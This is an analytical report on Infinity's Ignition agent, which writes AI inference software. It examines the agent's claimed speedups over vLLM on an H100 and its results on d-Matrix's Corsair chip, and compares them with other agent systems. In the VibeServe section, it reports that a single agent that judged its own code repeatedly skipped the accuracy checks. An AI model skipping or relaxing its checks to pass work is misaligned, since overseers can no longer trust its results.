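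Choosing the tools takes expertise too. Somebody had to realize that Corsair needed a compiler for memory placement and specify what it should optimize. Jain and Srivastava (2025) of d-Matrix had already identified the problem, and d-Matrix's engineers worked with Infinity on the project. Infinity is also hiring engineers to work on hardware enablement and maintain Infy, its inference library, so it evidently expects people to keep working on the software after Ignition has written it.

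Infinity hasn't published how many hours its engineers spent on Corsair or how often they stepped in. Those figures matter more to the business than whether the agent counts as autonomous. If three experts have to guide Ignition for two weeks on each new chip, Infinity can still be far cheaper than a traditional team, but its 26 employees can't take on many chips at once. CloudRift, which has its own reasons for stressing the difficulty, writes that the usual generate-and-benchmark loop can take weeks for one model on one card and still needs a human. It adds that the result doesn't carry over to the next model or card.

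### Does Ignition improve itself?

Infinity calls Ignition an example of "recursive self-improvement". In debates about AI, the phrase usually refers to something much more ambitious. *Recursive self-improvement, explained*, from the newsletter deeptechstars, defines it as an AI system improving the process that makes AI systems better, up to training a smarter successor without human involvement. That successor could then train a better one, and so on.

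Infinity uses the phrase in at least three ways. In the July release on Barchart, it means a feedback loop in which performance data "trains" the next generation of kernels. Kernels are pieces of code that Ignition produces, so this loop improves Ignition's output. In August, Infinity applied the phrase to an AI system that builds the training and inference software for future AI systems. Infinity gave its most specific explanation to SiliconANGLE, saying that Ignition records its successes and failures, builds tools that preserve successful techniques, and keeps a representation of the problems it has solved, so that later runs are more efficient.

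That last description is of an agent that accumulates tools and records, while the language model inside it can stay the same. On its second chip, such an agent might start with a working debugger, a list of tile sizes to try first and notes on mistakes to avoid. A model that retrains itself changes its own weights, so it might get better even at tasks for which it has no notes. None of Infinity's descriptions mentions Ignition changing the weights of the model it runs on. Nixon and Singh used "self-improvement" just as loosely for Omega's rewritten prompts and code.

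Accumulating tools can still be valuable, since a profiler built in one run helps Ignition write better kernels in the next. Recursive, another start-up, has a similar system that keeps useful context from earlier experiments. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, Recursive raised the best score on a set of 235 kernel-writing tasks from 0.699 to 0.754, which closed 18% of the gap to the estimated optimum. The score alone doesn't show how much of that gain came from the saved context and how much from a good model with plenty of computing time.

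The optimum also limits this kind of improvement. A kernel that runs at 92% of a chip's theoretical peak, as Infinity reported for matrix multiplication on Corsair, can get at most about 9% faster. The agent can move on to other kernels, models and chips, but each of those has a limit too. More recorded experience may help Ignition reach those limits sooner, without making it better at unrelated work.

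AI can also help itself more directly, by speeding up the software it runs on. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found a better way to divide up inference work, which made token generation more than 20% faster. At Meta, an agent called KernelEvolve continuously writes kernels for hundreds of models in production, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, calls the result a "self-refining system". Faster generation lets an agent try more ideas in the same time, but it doesn't make each idea better. Discussing OpenAI's use of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to optimize kernels, Turing Post says that AI can improve parts of the systems it runs on, but that this doesn't show a system developing successive generations of AI by itself. Infinity hasn't said whether Ignition's own model runs on software that Ignition wrote.

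Infinity also hasn't named the model Ignition uses. Omega used models from other companies, including Claude and Grok, and Ignition may well do the same. If so, a newer model from one of those companies could suddenly make Ignition better, and an outsider couldn't distinguish this from the benefit of its accumulated tools. Infinity could separate the two effects by running Ignition twice on a new chip with the same model, once with its old tools and records and once without, and comparing how long each run takes to reach the same speed.

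## What did the test against vLLM on an Nvidia chip show?

Infinity tested Ignition on a single Nvidia H100, a chip that already has excellent software. In one day, the agent wrote an inference engine for Qwen3-8B and raised its throughput from about 1,400 to more than 20,000 tokens per second. According to Infinity, that is 34% faster than vLLM.

The company gave these figures in July, but programmers had already discussed the work on Hacker News in March. The site frontpage, which republishes Hacker News threads, lists the post as "Surpassing vLLM with a Generated Inference Stack", with a link to a Qwen3 case study on Infinity's website. The person who posted it answered questions on the company's behalf, and those answers are the main public source for how Infinity ran the test.

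### Two baselines

Ignition's final engine is measured against its own first attempt in the 14-fold figure and against vLLM in the 34% figure. Infinity's July release, on Barchart, conflates the two, saying in one passage that Infinity improved the model's throughput in a day by 34% and in another by 14-fold.

Ignition's first engine had to become nearly 11 times as fast to match vLLM, which is free software and ran at an implied 14,900 tokens per second.

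Much of that probably came from handling more requests at once. An H100 can produce at most about 410 tokens per second for a single request with this model, so even the first engine must have served at least four at once. That engine didn't yet have paged attention. If it instead reserved memory for the longest text the model allows, it had room for only eleven requests, and even the fastest kernels could not have taken it past 4,500 tokens per second.

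A larger batch can multiply throughput without any change to the software. *llm deployment*, a page of benchmark results, reports a test of vLLM with a 120-billion-weight model on one Nvidia B200. Throughput rose from 589 to 4,000 tokens per second when the number of simultaneous requests increased from 4 to 64. The typical wait for the first token also rose, from 117 to 466 milliseconds.

Infinity wants to sell software for new chips that vLLM doesn't support, so catching up with vLLM in a day may matter more than the final 34%. But the H100 is well documented, which made Ignition's task easier than it would be on an unfamiliar chip.

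The size of the lead is also uncertain. In March, one commenter wrote that 15% better speed wasn't worth the risk of an unknown engine. Infinity's representative called the criticism fair and didn't correct the number, so 15% may be what the company first published. The lead could have grown because the engine improved or because Infinity later ran the comparison with different settings. In the earlier fee example, a 15% lead over vLLM would earn Infinity $48,000 instead of $108,000.

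### How close to the chip's limit?

Infinity's release doesn't give the number of simultaneous requests or the length of the texts, but the H100's memory bandwidth narrows down the possibilities. The table gives the maximum tokens per second the chip could generate with one-byte weights, which Infinity used, and a KV cache that stores each number in two bytes. "Context" means the average number of tokens in the prompt and the answer so far.

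| Requests at once | Average context | Ceiling, tokens per second | vLLM at 14,900 | Infinity at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | near zero | 26,100 | 57% | 77% |
| 64 | 500 | 16,600 | 90% | above the ceiling |
| 128 | 500 | 24,300 | 61% | 82% |
| 256 | 250 | 48,600 | 31% | 41% |
| 256 | 500 | 31,700 | 47% | 63% |
| 256 | 1,000 | 18,700 | 80% | above the ceiling |

On the Nvidia chip, a better engine could be at most about 22% faster than Infinity's with 128 requests and 500 tokens of context, but it could be more than twice as fast with 256 shorter requests.

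If the 20,000 tokens were all output, though, the texts must have been short. An H100 can't reach that rate with an average context above about 1,000 tokens, even when the cache fills all the memory left by the weights. A one-byte cache would raise the limit to about 2,000. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra of the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *AgentX* (2026) that long conversations with AI agents now dominate inference traffic. Their benchmark for these conversations includes contexts of up to a million tokens. An engine that leads on short chats could lose its lead with contexts that long, because reading the cache would take most of the time.

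The limit would be much looser if Infinity also counted prompt tokens, since prefill takes far less time per token than decode. With prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 100, only about 1,800 of every 20,000 tokens per second would be output. Both ways of counting are common. vLLM (2026) advertised 25,000 "total" tokens per second per GPU for Qwen3.5, and "total" normally means prompt and answer tokens together.

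### Leaving out speculative decoding

Neither engine used speculative decoding in the test. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. The engine accepts the drafted tokens in order until one fails the check, replaces that one with a token from the large model, and discards the rest. With the right acceptance rule, the answers have the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding, so only the speed changes.

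If each drafted token has a chance a of passing once the ones before it have passed, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average yield is:

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

The 1 in the formula is the token that the large model generates itself. vLLM's account of how it topped a speed leaderboard describes a test with DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, on eight Nvidia B300 chips. With one drafted token and an acceptance rate of about 90%, the formula predicts 1.9 tokens per pass. The measured speed for a single request rose from 125 to 234 tokens per second, a factor of 1.87.

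Speculative decoding helps less when the chip is busy, because the large model does arithmetic for every drafted token, including those it rejects. For Qwen3-8B on an H100 with short texts, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 295 requests at once without drafting, about 148 with one drafted token per request, and about 74 with three. These numbers are higher for longer texts, because the chip can read a request's cache once for all of its drafted tokens. HelixML's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Eight GPUs* (2026) also reports that speculative decoding helped at low load.

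When a commenter objected that the test left out speculative decoding, Infinity's representative replied that it would help both engines about equally. That is roughly true, but drafting tokens also takes time, and adding the same delay to both engines shrinks Infinity's percentage lead. If a step takes 1 millisecond in Infinity's engine and 1.34 in vLLM, adding 0.2 milliseconds of drafting to each cuts the lead from 34% to 28%.

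Leaving out speculative decoding matters more for a customer with few users at a time. vLLM already includes it, but Ignition would have to write it. At low load, vLLM would probably beat Infinity's engine if only vLLM used speculative decoding.

### Why an engine for one model can be faster

Infinity's representative attributed the speed to building the whole stack for one model. Luu (2026) writes in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator, and that this breadth makes it hard to keep stable. Someone writing an engine only for Qwen3-8B can assume that there are always 36 layers and that every token's vector has 4,096 numbers. They can then choose tile sizes for those shapes, fuse operations that always follow one another, and leave out code for features the model doesn't use.

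vLLM's developers ran into the cost of generality with Qwen3.5. Their engine searches a model for familiar sequences of operations and replaces each with a fused kernel. Qwen3.5 uses an unusual form of normalization, so vLLM failed to recognize one of these sequences. The output was correct, but the chips spent roughly half of the decode time combining results from different chips in separate steps. Somebody writing an engine for Qwen3.5 alone would have written the fused version directly.

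Fusing also reduces the time spent starting kernels. DeepSeek V3.2 needed about 33 kernels per layer in the attention path, and vLLM's developers set out to reduce that to about ten. This made a single request 1.28 times as fast, because starting the kernels had taken longer than running them. In a large batch, many requests share the startup time, so fusing helps less. The developers' work on Qwen3.5 raised throughput by 10% at 256 simultaneous requests.

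Infinity's 34% is large by comparison, since its test must have involved at least 49 simultaneous requests if it counted only output. Cloudflare, which runs a global network of data centres, wrote its own engine and found it was up to 7% faster than vLLM 0.10.0 on an otherwise idle H100. Cloudflare also says that vLLM performs best when serving one model on a powerful dedicated machine, which is how Infinity tested it. On the same type of chip, an agent-written engine from Kamahori and colleagues only matched vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3-8B.

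Ignition may have found improvements that these teams missed, or vLLM may not have been running at its best. When vLLM's developers tuned the engine for MiniMax M3 on AMD chips, throughput rose by 8% to 46%, depending on the load. One kernel for multiplying matrices was fastest with few or moderate numbers of requests, and another was fastest only with long prompts and many requests. Infinity could have beaten vLLM's default settings by 34% and still have had a much smaller lead over a well-tuned copy.

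Infinity also tested Ignition against only one engine, vLLM. NVIDIA supports Qwen3 on other engines, including SGLang and its own TensorRT-LLM, and a customer would want to know whether Ignition beats the fastest of them.

A general engine can adopt improvements made for one model. vLLM's developers have added or are adding their changes for DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 to the public code. They also use agents, and vLLM's *speculative decoding* page mentions "agent-driven optimization" that made decoding 2.71 times as fast for Beam-1.0, a model from the company Reflection.

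### Would the lead hold elsewhere?

Several commenters doubted that the result would carry over to other conditions, and one pointed out that companies rarely make money from models as small as Qwen3-8B. Model size does affect the comparison. With 128 requests at once, the 34% lead works out to 6.4 milliseconds per step for Infinity's engine and 8.6 for vLLM. If the 2.2-millisecond difference comes from lower fixed overhead, the same saving on a larger model with a 30-millisecond step would raise throughput by only 8%. Very large models also have to run on several chips, and Ignition's engine for a single H100 didn't need to handle communication between chips.

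Another commenter asked for results with two-byte numbers. Infinity's representative had none but expected the improvement to hold, and said the company chose one-byte numbers as the best compromise between quality and speed. That choice is reasonable for a real service, since *Qwen3.5 27B Latency and Throughput* (Marie, 2026) found in tests that versions of Qwen3.5 with smaller numbers usually perform very close to the original.

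But the lead would probably shrink with two-byte weights. Both engines would read another 8.2 GB at each step, which takes 2.4 milliseconds. In the example with 128 requests, the steps would then take about 8.8 and 11.0 milliseconds, and the lead would fall from 34% to 25%. It could fall further if Ignition's best kernels are the ones for one-byte numbers.

The missing latency figures are a more serious problem. Infinity's representative, when asked about the delay for each request, the time to the first token and how much these vary, said the company needed to collect more measurements for its next engine. An engine can increase throughput by delaying requests to form larger batches. If Infinity's engine did this and vLLM didn't, some of the 34% gain came from making users wait longer.

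Others asked for the code, partly to check whether the faster engine still gave correct answers. Infinity hadn't released it and was still debating whether to. The representative also said a third party was verifying the results. In July, four months later, Nixon told SiliconANGLE that nobody had independently validated the test, and Infinity's August release on Barchart doesn't mention it.

### A comparison others could repeat

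Infinity could let others check the speed without publishing its code by giving them access to the running engine and the exact settings for vLLM. The vLLM version number is essential because the software changes quickly. Luu counted 1,918 changes to its main code in June 2026, or about 64 a day.

Both engines would also need the same prompts, answer lengths, number formats and memory limits. The testers would then raise the number of simultaneous requests step by step, recording throughput and latency each time. The results would show whether Infinity's engine outperforms vLLM at every load or only at some, such as at 256 requests but not at eight.

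According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings*, its public benchmark, InferenceX, tests each chip at many levels of load and then compares them at the point where every user gets 50 tokens per second. A chip therefore can't rank well by serving a huge batch too slowly for its users. At 50 tokens per second each, a total of 20,000 would mean that Infinity's H100 was serving 400 users at once. With a cache that uses two bytes per value, the chip has enough memory bandwidth for that only if the users' contexts average less than about 1,000 tokens.

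InferenceX lists the engine, number format and type of work beside its results, which helps readers spot uneven comparisons. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, AMD's MI355X runs Qwen3.5 at about the same cost as Nvidia's B200 when prompts have about 8,000 tokens and answers about 1,000. On long agent conversations, the AMD chip is 58% cheaper. The first comparison uses four-bit numbers on the AMD chip and eight-bit numbers on Nvidia's, while the second uses eight-bit numbers on both. Without those labels, a reader might attribute the whole change in relative cost to the type of work.

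InferenceX mostly compares chips running well-known engines. GPU MODE's *Inference Engine Hackathon*, a contest to write an engine from scratch for one Qwen3.5 model on eight Nvidia H200s, is closer to Infinity's case. The organizers published the throughput test, vLLM's scores and a correctness test that every entry had to pass. Infinity could publish a similar test for Qwen3-8B on one H100 and let anyone try to beat its engine with a better-tuned vLLM.

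## What did Infinity achieve on d-Matrix's Corsair chip?

Infinity ran its other published test on Corsair, d-Matrix's accelerator, which has far less software than the H100. In the August release on Barchart, the company says Ignition reached 92% of the chip's theoretical peak, on matrix multiplication only, within 10 hours of getting access to it. Three models were running from prompt to answer within 10 days. Neither Infinity's press releases nor d-Matrix's post about the project gives the tokens per second for any of the models.

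### A chip that multiplies inside its memory

A GPU keeps its main memory separate from its arithmetic units, while Corsair has processing components inside the memory (SiliconANGLE, 2025). d-Matrix's engineers built a multiplier into the memory cell itself, according to a company white paper (d-Matrix, 2024). Bhoja says one array of these cells can handle a block of 64 × 64 eight-bit weights. The weights travel only a short distance, which saves time and energy.

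Corsair is a card that plugs into a server and carries two packages with four chiplets each. Chiplets are small chips that work together like one large chip, and they are cheaper to make because a defect ruins only a small piece of silicon. Each chiplet has four groups of cores, which d-Matrix calls quads. Each quad has four slices, and each slice has two cores, so the whole card has 32 quads, 128 slices and 256 cores.

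The fast memory is just as spread out. Srivastava and colleagues show 6 MB of SRAM for each core, which d-Matrix calls the stash, and another 4 MB shared by the two cores in a slice. The stash holds weights, and the shared memory holds temporary results. That makes 16 MB per slice and about 2 GB per card. Bhoja says each stash runs at 614 GB per second, so 256 of them deliver about 157 TB per second, close to the 150 TB per second that d-Matrix advertises. But the card reaches that speed only when every core is reading from its own stash.

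| | One Corsair card | One Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights and cache | 2 GB at 150 TB/s | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s |
| Additional slower memory | up to 256 GB at 0.4 TB/s | none |
| Eight-bit operations per second, theoretical peak | 2,400 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Requests at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights | 8 | 295 |

The last row uses Erdil's formula with one byte per weight. Because Corsair needs so few simultaneous requests with its weights in SRAM, it suits services that must answer quickly, such as voice assistants.

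The drawback is that 2 GB is very little. A larger model needs several cards or has to use the slower memory, which d-Matrix calls "Capacity Mode" and recommends for work that isn't urgent. Reading Qwen3-8B's weights from the slower memory at one byte each would take about 20 milliseconds per token, which limits a single user to about 49 tokens per second, compared with about 410 on an H100.

Corsair's block floating point saves some space by storing each number in a group as a small integer, with one scale shared by the whole group. Suppose three weights are 0.9, 0.35 and 0.02. With four bits and a scale of 1/8, they become 7, 3 and 0, which stand for 0.875, 0.375 and 0. With eight bits and a scale of 1/128, they become 115, 45 and 3, or about 0.898, 0.352 and 0.023. Four-bit numbers take half the space of eight-bit ones, and Corsair can process them at up to 9,600 trillion operations per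 second, but small weights can round to zero when they share a scale with large ones.

### The software d-Matrix already had

d-Matrix had written its own full software stack for Corsair, called Aviator, well before Infinity arrived. According to the 2024 white paper, it includes a collection of adapted PyTorch models, and developers can write their own kernels in Triton, an open-source language for this purpose. Bhoja adds that Aviator's inference engine supports paged attention, continuous batching and speculative decoding, and that the card can generate token after token without waiting for instructions from the server.

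In October 2025, Srivastava and colleagues listed better performance, kernel libraries and support for more operations as the next steps for Aviator. Infinity could therefore have saved d-Matrix a lot of work, but Corsair already had some software when Infinity started.

It is unclear how much Ignition relied on Aviator. 商傳媒's *AI晶片軟體新創Infinity獲1500萬美元融資 估值達1億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Infinity developed every model layer from scratch for the new architecture. Infinity could have done that and still used d-Matrix's driver, firmware and runtime to start the programs on the card.

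Neither company's announcement compares Ignition's result with the same Qwen3 model running on Aviator, which would be the natural baseline. If Aviator already ran the model at a similar speed, Ignition's main contribution would be saving engineers' time. If Aviator couldn't run it at all, ten days would be much more impressive.

### Ten hours and ten days

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Ignition reached up to 92% of the theoretical peak by spreading matrix multiplication over all 32 of the chip's computing units. These are presumably the 32 quads. If the test used eight-bit numbers, 92% of the peak is about 2,200 trillion operations per second. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would take 62 microseconds at that rate, compared with 57 at the peak.

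Getting that close to the limit takes careful scheduling, because a core has nothing to multiply while it waits for data. According to Bhoja's slides, Aviator avoids this by having each core load its next block while it multiplies the current one, and by having the chip send the same data or command to many cores at once. Bhoja presented these methods in August 2025, so an agent working on Corsair in 2026 could have had a good idea of where to start.

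Corsair's fast memory also helps, because software can keep the arithmetic units busy while reusing each weight much less often than on an H100. That probably makes it easier to reach a high percentage of the peak on Corsair, although Ignition had much less example code to learn from.

The ten hours don't include work Infinity did before it got access to the hardware, such as reading documentation or building tools. Nixon says in the August release that the company built "a large part of an alternative to CUDA" in "a matter of weeks", which suggests that the whole project took longer than ten days. The comparison with CUDA is also a stretch, because CUDA covers training, scientific computing and many generations of GPUs, while Infinity has reported three families of models on one accelerator.

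Running three families in ten days would still be a good result, because each needs different code. Qwen3 uses ordinary attention in every layer. Qwen3.5 uses linear attention in three out of four layers, which replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size block of data. Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, limits most of its layers to a window of recent tokens. An agent that could only copy one design would have struggled with the other two.

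d-Matrix confirms part of this. In its post, it says the teams got complete versions of several models working, though it describes only Qwen3. It attributes the timings to Infinity and doesn't mention the 92%, even though its own engineers worked on the project and could have checked both. The Next Web also noted that the results come from Infinity itself.

### Splitting a model over one card

Infinity says it divided the work on Corsair in four ways. As an example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with 16 query heads each, and every token's vector has 2,048 numbers, according to Qwen's configuration file.

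Pipelining places some layers on one package and the rest on the other, so each package would hold 14 layers in this example. A token's vector then crosses between the packages only once on its way through the layers. Bhoja gives a delay of 115 nanoseconds for a message between chiplets in the same package and 400 for one over a bridge between packages, so fewer crossings mean less delay. But a request can use only one package at a time, so the engine needs at least two groups of requests, one on each package, to keep both busy.

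Inside a package, Infinity uses tensor parallelism to divide each large matrix among 16 "gangs". Infinity doesn't define the term, but gangs are probably what d-Matrix calls quads, because both come between chiplets and slices in lists of the chip's parts, and each package has 16 quads. Each gang gets 128 of the 2,048 columns in Qwen3-1.7B's query matrix, which is the width of one attention head. The gang therefore produces the query for one complete head and can compute that head's attention without data from the other gangs. Infinity calls this head-parallel attention.

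d-Matrix's engineers had already noticed how well this fits. Srivastava and colleagues list models with 16 or 32 attention heads and point out that such models map neatly onto the card's quads. Ignition may have found the same arrangement by searching, but the idea was already public.

If the gangs don't communicate during attention, the key-value cache takes up twice as much memory. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves two gangs, and both need a copy of the same keys and values. At one byte per number, the cache takes up about 115 kilobytes per token instead of 57.

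The gangs do have to communicate afterwards. The next matrix combines the results of all 16 heads, so each gang can calculate only part of every number in the token's new vector. The chip has to add up the 16 partial results before it can continue, and do so again after the feed-forward part.

With batch parallelism, Infinity keeps each conversation's KV cache in its own slices, so a core can read the cache from nearby memory and one user's conversation can't easily overwrite another's. A gang has four slices, so it could work on four conversations at once if each takes one slice. However, a short conversation would leave much of its slice empty, a kind of waste that paged attention avoids.

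The weights stay in place during both prefill and decode, and MemoryScope plans how temporary results share the remaining space. At one byte per number, a 1,000-token prompt produces about 12 MB of temporary data in the feed-forward part of each Qwen3-1.7B layer. Keeping this data for all 28 layers would take 344 MB, or a sixth of the card's fast memory.

### Which models fit?

Infinity's August release names Qwen3 but doesn't give the model's size, and the family's ordinary models range from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The layout narrows this down because it assigns one head to each of 16 gangs, so the model should have 16 query heads. According to Qwen's model cards, only Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B have 16.

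The memory calculation gives the same answer. The table assumes that each group of 32 numbers shares one eight-bit scale, as in the industry standard for these formats, which adds a quarter of a bit per number. The last two columns show how many tokens of cache, across all conversations, fit in the rest of the 2 GB if the cache uses one byte per number and each gang keeps its own copy of the keys and values it needs.

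| Model | Query heads | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | Tokens of cache, 8-bit weights | Tokens of cache, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 0.62 GB | 0.32 GB | 12,000 | 14,700 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 1.75 GB | 0.90 GB | 2,200 | 9,600 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 4.1 GB | 2.1 GB | none | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 8.5 GB | 4.4 GB | none | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.3 GB | 7.9 GB | none | none |
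| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 33.8 GB | 17.4 GB | none | none |

The real limits are lower because temporary results need space too. At eight bits, Qwen3-1.7B could serve four users with about 500 tokens each, which is enough for a short exchange but not a long document.

So Infinity probably ran Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-1.7B. It could have run a larger model if a gang handled several heads in turn and the model was spread over more cards. Qwen3-8B would need five cards at eight bits or three at four bits. But Infinity describes splitting the layers over "the card's two packages", which suggests it used a single card. Bhoja also says Corsair can store weights compressed to as little as a fifth of their size and decompress them as it reads them. That could make room for a larger model, though Infinity doesn't mention using it.

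The sizes of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 models are even less certain, because Infinity describes the layout only for Qwen3. Gemma4-12B, which CloudRift used in its tests, would take 6.4 GB at four bits and need four cards.

Infinity calls all three "frontier models", a term that usually refers to the most capable models available, but a model with 1.7 billion weights is small enough to run on a phone. Small models are useful on a chip like this, and Bhoja argues that AI agents will increasingly rely on them for specialized tasks. But if the three models were this small, the result is weak evidence of how Infinity would perform with the large models used for most demanding work, which would have to run on dozens or hundreds of Corsair cards.

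### From fast multiplication to fast answers

Matrix multiplication can't reach 92% of the peak when Corsair generates text for a single user. Each one-byte weight is used for two operations, so memory bandwidth of 150 TB per second allows only 300 trillion operations per second, or 12.5% of the peak. Infinity must have measured the 92% with many rows of input at once, as in prefill or a large batch.

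d-Matrix mainly wants Corsair to handle decode, not prefill. It sells the chip for use with GPUs that handle prefill, according to Converge Digest's *d-Matrix ramps Corsair AI inference platform into full production*. *Efficient Heterogeneous Large Language Model Decoding* (2024) describes how a service can save money by giving the two stages to different types of chip. Customers would therefore care more about how fast Ignition's code generates tokens than how fast it multiplies large matrices.

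d-Matrix's own forecasts show the difference. In its launch announcement, d-Matrix (2024) projected that a server with eight Corsair cards would generate 60,000 tokens per second with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so the server would perform 960 trillion per second. Even in this favourable projection, that is only 5% of its theoretical peak of 19,200 trillion. For Llama 3 70B on 64 cards, the projected speed of 30,000 tokens per second works out to less than 3% of the peak.

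The white paper gives a batch size of 48 requests for the smaller model, so each step would take 0.8 milliseconds. At the theoretical peak, the arithmetic would take 0.04 milliseconds of that. If matrix multiplication ran at 46% of the peak instead of 92%, the step would take about 5% longer. Users would hardly notice faster multiplication unless the rest of the step also sped up.

Communication takes up some of that time. In the Qwen3-1.7B example, the gangs have to combine their results twice in each of the 28 layers. Bhoja's method uses two rounds of messages between the chiplets in a package each time, with a delay of at least 115 nanoseconds per round. That adds up to 13 microseconds per token. Reading all the weights takes 23 microseconds, because only one package is working on the token at any moment. Bhoja says these exchanges usually force the chip to wait and describes their delay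 as "drowning out" its arithmetic power.

Sampling can be even slower if the data is in the wrong place. To choose a token, Qwen3-1.7B multiplies its final vector by a table of 311 million weights, with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The chip can read the table from SRAM in a few microseconds. If the table didn't fit there and the software put it in the slower memory, reading it would take 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole step would take more than 20 times as long, even if every matrix multiplication in the 28 layers ran perfectly.

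Attention also takes longer as the conversation grows. d-Matrix says in its post about the work with Infinity that measurements of individual kernels aren't enough. That is a good reason to publish the speed of the whole model, but the post doesn't include it.

The 92% would matter more if Corsair handled only the feed-forward part of each layer. That part is mostly matrix multiplication and doesn't need the KV cache. *How accelerating feed-forward networks in disaggregated inference pipelines power next-generation AI* (Lynley, 2026) describes moving it to a separate accelerator. d-Matrix has since tried this with Corsair and an H100, according to a headline in its *Newsroom*. With enough requests at once, fast multiplication on Corsair would directly speed up such a system, but the two chips would have to exchange data in every layer.

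### Figures from actual use

d-Matrix's monthly newsletter is a good place to see what is missing. In the July issue, d-Matrix (2026) says a partnership with the cloud company Parasail, which combines Corsair with Nvidia GPUs, makes inference up to ten times as fast and more cost-efficient. The item on Infinity says only that the teams got complete Qwen3 inference working. d-Matrix may not have wanted to publish the speed of an early version, or the software may not have been fast enough to advertise.

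Power figures would also help, because d-Matrix promotes Corsair as an energy-efficient chip. Bhoja lists a maximum of 600 watts per card and expects normal work to use 60% to 80% of the power measured in a stress test. But energy per token also depends on speed. A card that draws 400 watts uses 0.4 joules per token at 1,000 tokens per second and 0.04 joules at 10,000. Without a throughput figure, nobody can tell whether Ignition's software makes good use of the hardware.

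Infinity may already have a service that could provide these numbers. In its August release, Infinity says Corsair "now runs production-quality inference via the Infinity d-Matrix Cloud", but gives no prices, customers, models or speeds. In November, d-Matrix announced its own Demo Cloud, which it says customers can start evaluating within minutes. The announcement's headline doesn't mention Infinity, so the service may run on Aviator instead of code from Ignition.

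## What have other tests found about AI agents that write inference software?

Other groups have also had agents write inference software, and they have published more than Infinity about how they tested it. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they compared their agents with different things. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the University of Washington that wrote inference engines up to six times as fast as existing software. In *InferenceBench* (2026), a test by researchers in Tübingen, Germany, the best of 15 agents lost to a program that tried vLLM's settings at random.

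### Agents with separate jobs

VibeServe's user supplies the model, a correct but slow version of its code, a script that checks answers against that version, a script that measures speed, and a description of the hardware. Four kinds of agent then take turns:

1. The Orchestrator picks the next improvement from a list of open issues. It can also go back to an earlier version that ran faster.
2. The Implementer writes the code.
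3. The Judge runs the accuracy script, reads the changes and looks for signs of cheating. If it finds a problem, the Implementer tries again.
4. The Evaluator measures the speed of a version that has passed, finds out where the time goes and suggests what to try next.

Each agent starts with only its task and the files, not the other agents' working history. The researchers separated the jobs because an agent that checks its own code may relax its standards to get a difficult optimization through. They tested this setup on an H100 with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The full team reached about 10,000 tokens per second in 25 hours. When a single agent wrote, judged and measured its own code, it repeatedly skipped the checks and reached 617 tokens per second in 35 hours.

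The agents also have a library of notes on techniques such as continuous batching, drawn from research papers and the source code of mature engines. Without the notes, the agents stalled at 1,100 tokens per second after two days, mostly because they kept adjusting small settings instead of making larger changes. Much of VibeServe's performance therefore depends on what human engineers had already worked out. The general techniques carry over to a new chip, but notes on its kernels would have to come from another source, such as the profilers and decompilers Infinity says it builds.

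### Large gains where a feature was missing

The researchers first tried VibeServe on six tasks, one of them on two machines. The L4 in the table is a smaller Nvidia GPU.

| Task | Hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text generation, Llama-3.1-8B | H100 | vLLM | same throughput |
| Code editing, Qwen3-32B | H100 | vLLM without speculative decoding | 5.95 times as fast |
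| Questions about one long shared text, Olmo-Hybrid-7B | L4 | vLLM | 3.45 times the throughput |
| Live transcription, Moonshine | L4 | a plugin for vLLM | first text 1.69 times as fast |
| Output in the JSON data format, Llama-3.1-8B | MacBook | plain decoding | 2.6 times as fast |
| Image generation, Show-o2 | MacBook | the model's own PyTorch code | 6.27 times as fast |
| Image generation, Show-o2 | H100 | the model's own PyTorch code | 1.27 times as fast |

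When Kamahori and colleagues announced the system in May, they reported gains of 1.69 to 6.27 times on unusual targets. That range excludes the image model on the H100, where the typical waiting time fell from 873 to 687 milliseconds.

In the code-editing case, someone who asks a model to rename a variable gets back almost the same file, so they can send the old file along as a prediction. The engine uses it as the draft for speculative decoding and checks 16 tokens at a time. If the model changes five tokens in an 800-token file, ordinary decoding takes 800 passes, while checking in blocks of 16 takes about 60 (50 for an unchanged file, plus one or two for each change). The measured gain was smaller than this, probably because checking 16 tokens takes longer than generating one and the model still has to read the prompt. vLLM has speculative decoding but doesn't let users supply the draft.

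The shared-text case is similar. Every request began with the same 32,000 tokens and added 128 of its own. Some of Olmo-Hybrid's layers use linear attention, so each new token overwrites their fixed-size summary of the text. An engine can reuse that summary for the next request only if it saved a copy exactly where the shared text ended. vLLM can either save a copy every 80 tokens, which fills the L4's memory with unneeded copies, or save one at the end of each prompt, where the requests already differ. It therefore processed the 32,000 tokens again for every request, while the agents' engine saved a single copy at the end of the shared text.

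But the agents didn't need a new engine to do this. In a second run, the researchers gave them vLLM's source code as a starting point. The agents added the missing reuse of the shared text and took about half the time to match the engine they had written from scratch. Switching the feature off in the modified vLLM cut its throughput from 75 to 6 tokens per second. Anyone with this workload would benefit from the 3.45-fold gain, but it comes mostly from one missing feature that vLLM's developers could add.

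Starting from existing code helped less with Moonshine and Show-o2. vLLM had no suitable structure for either model, and the agents wrote their code outside it.

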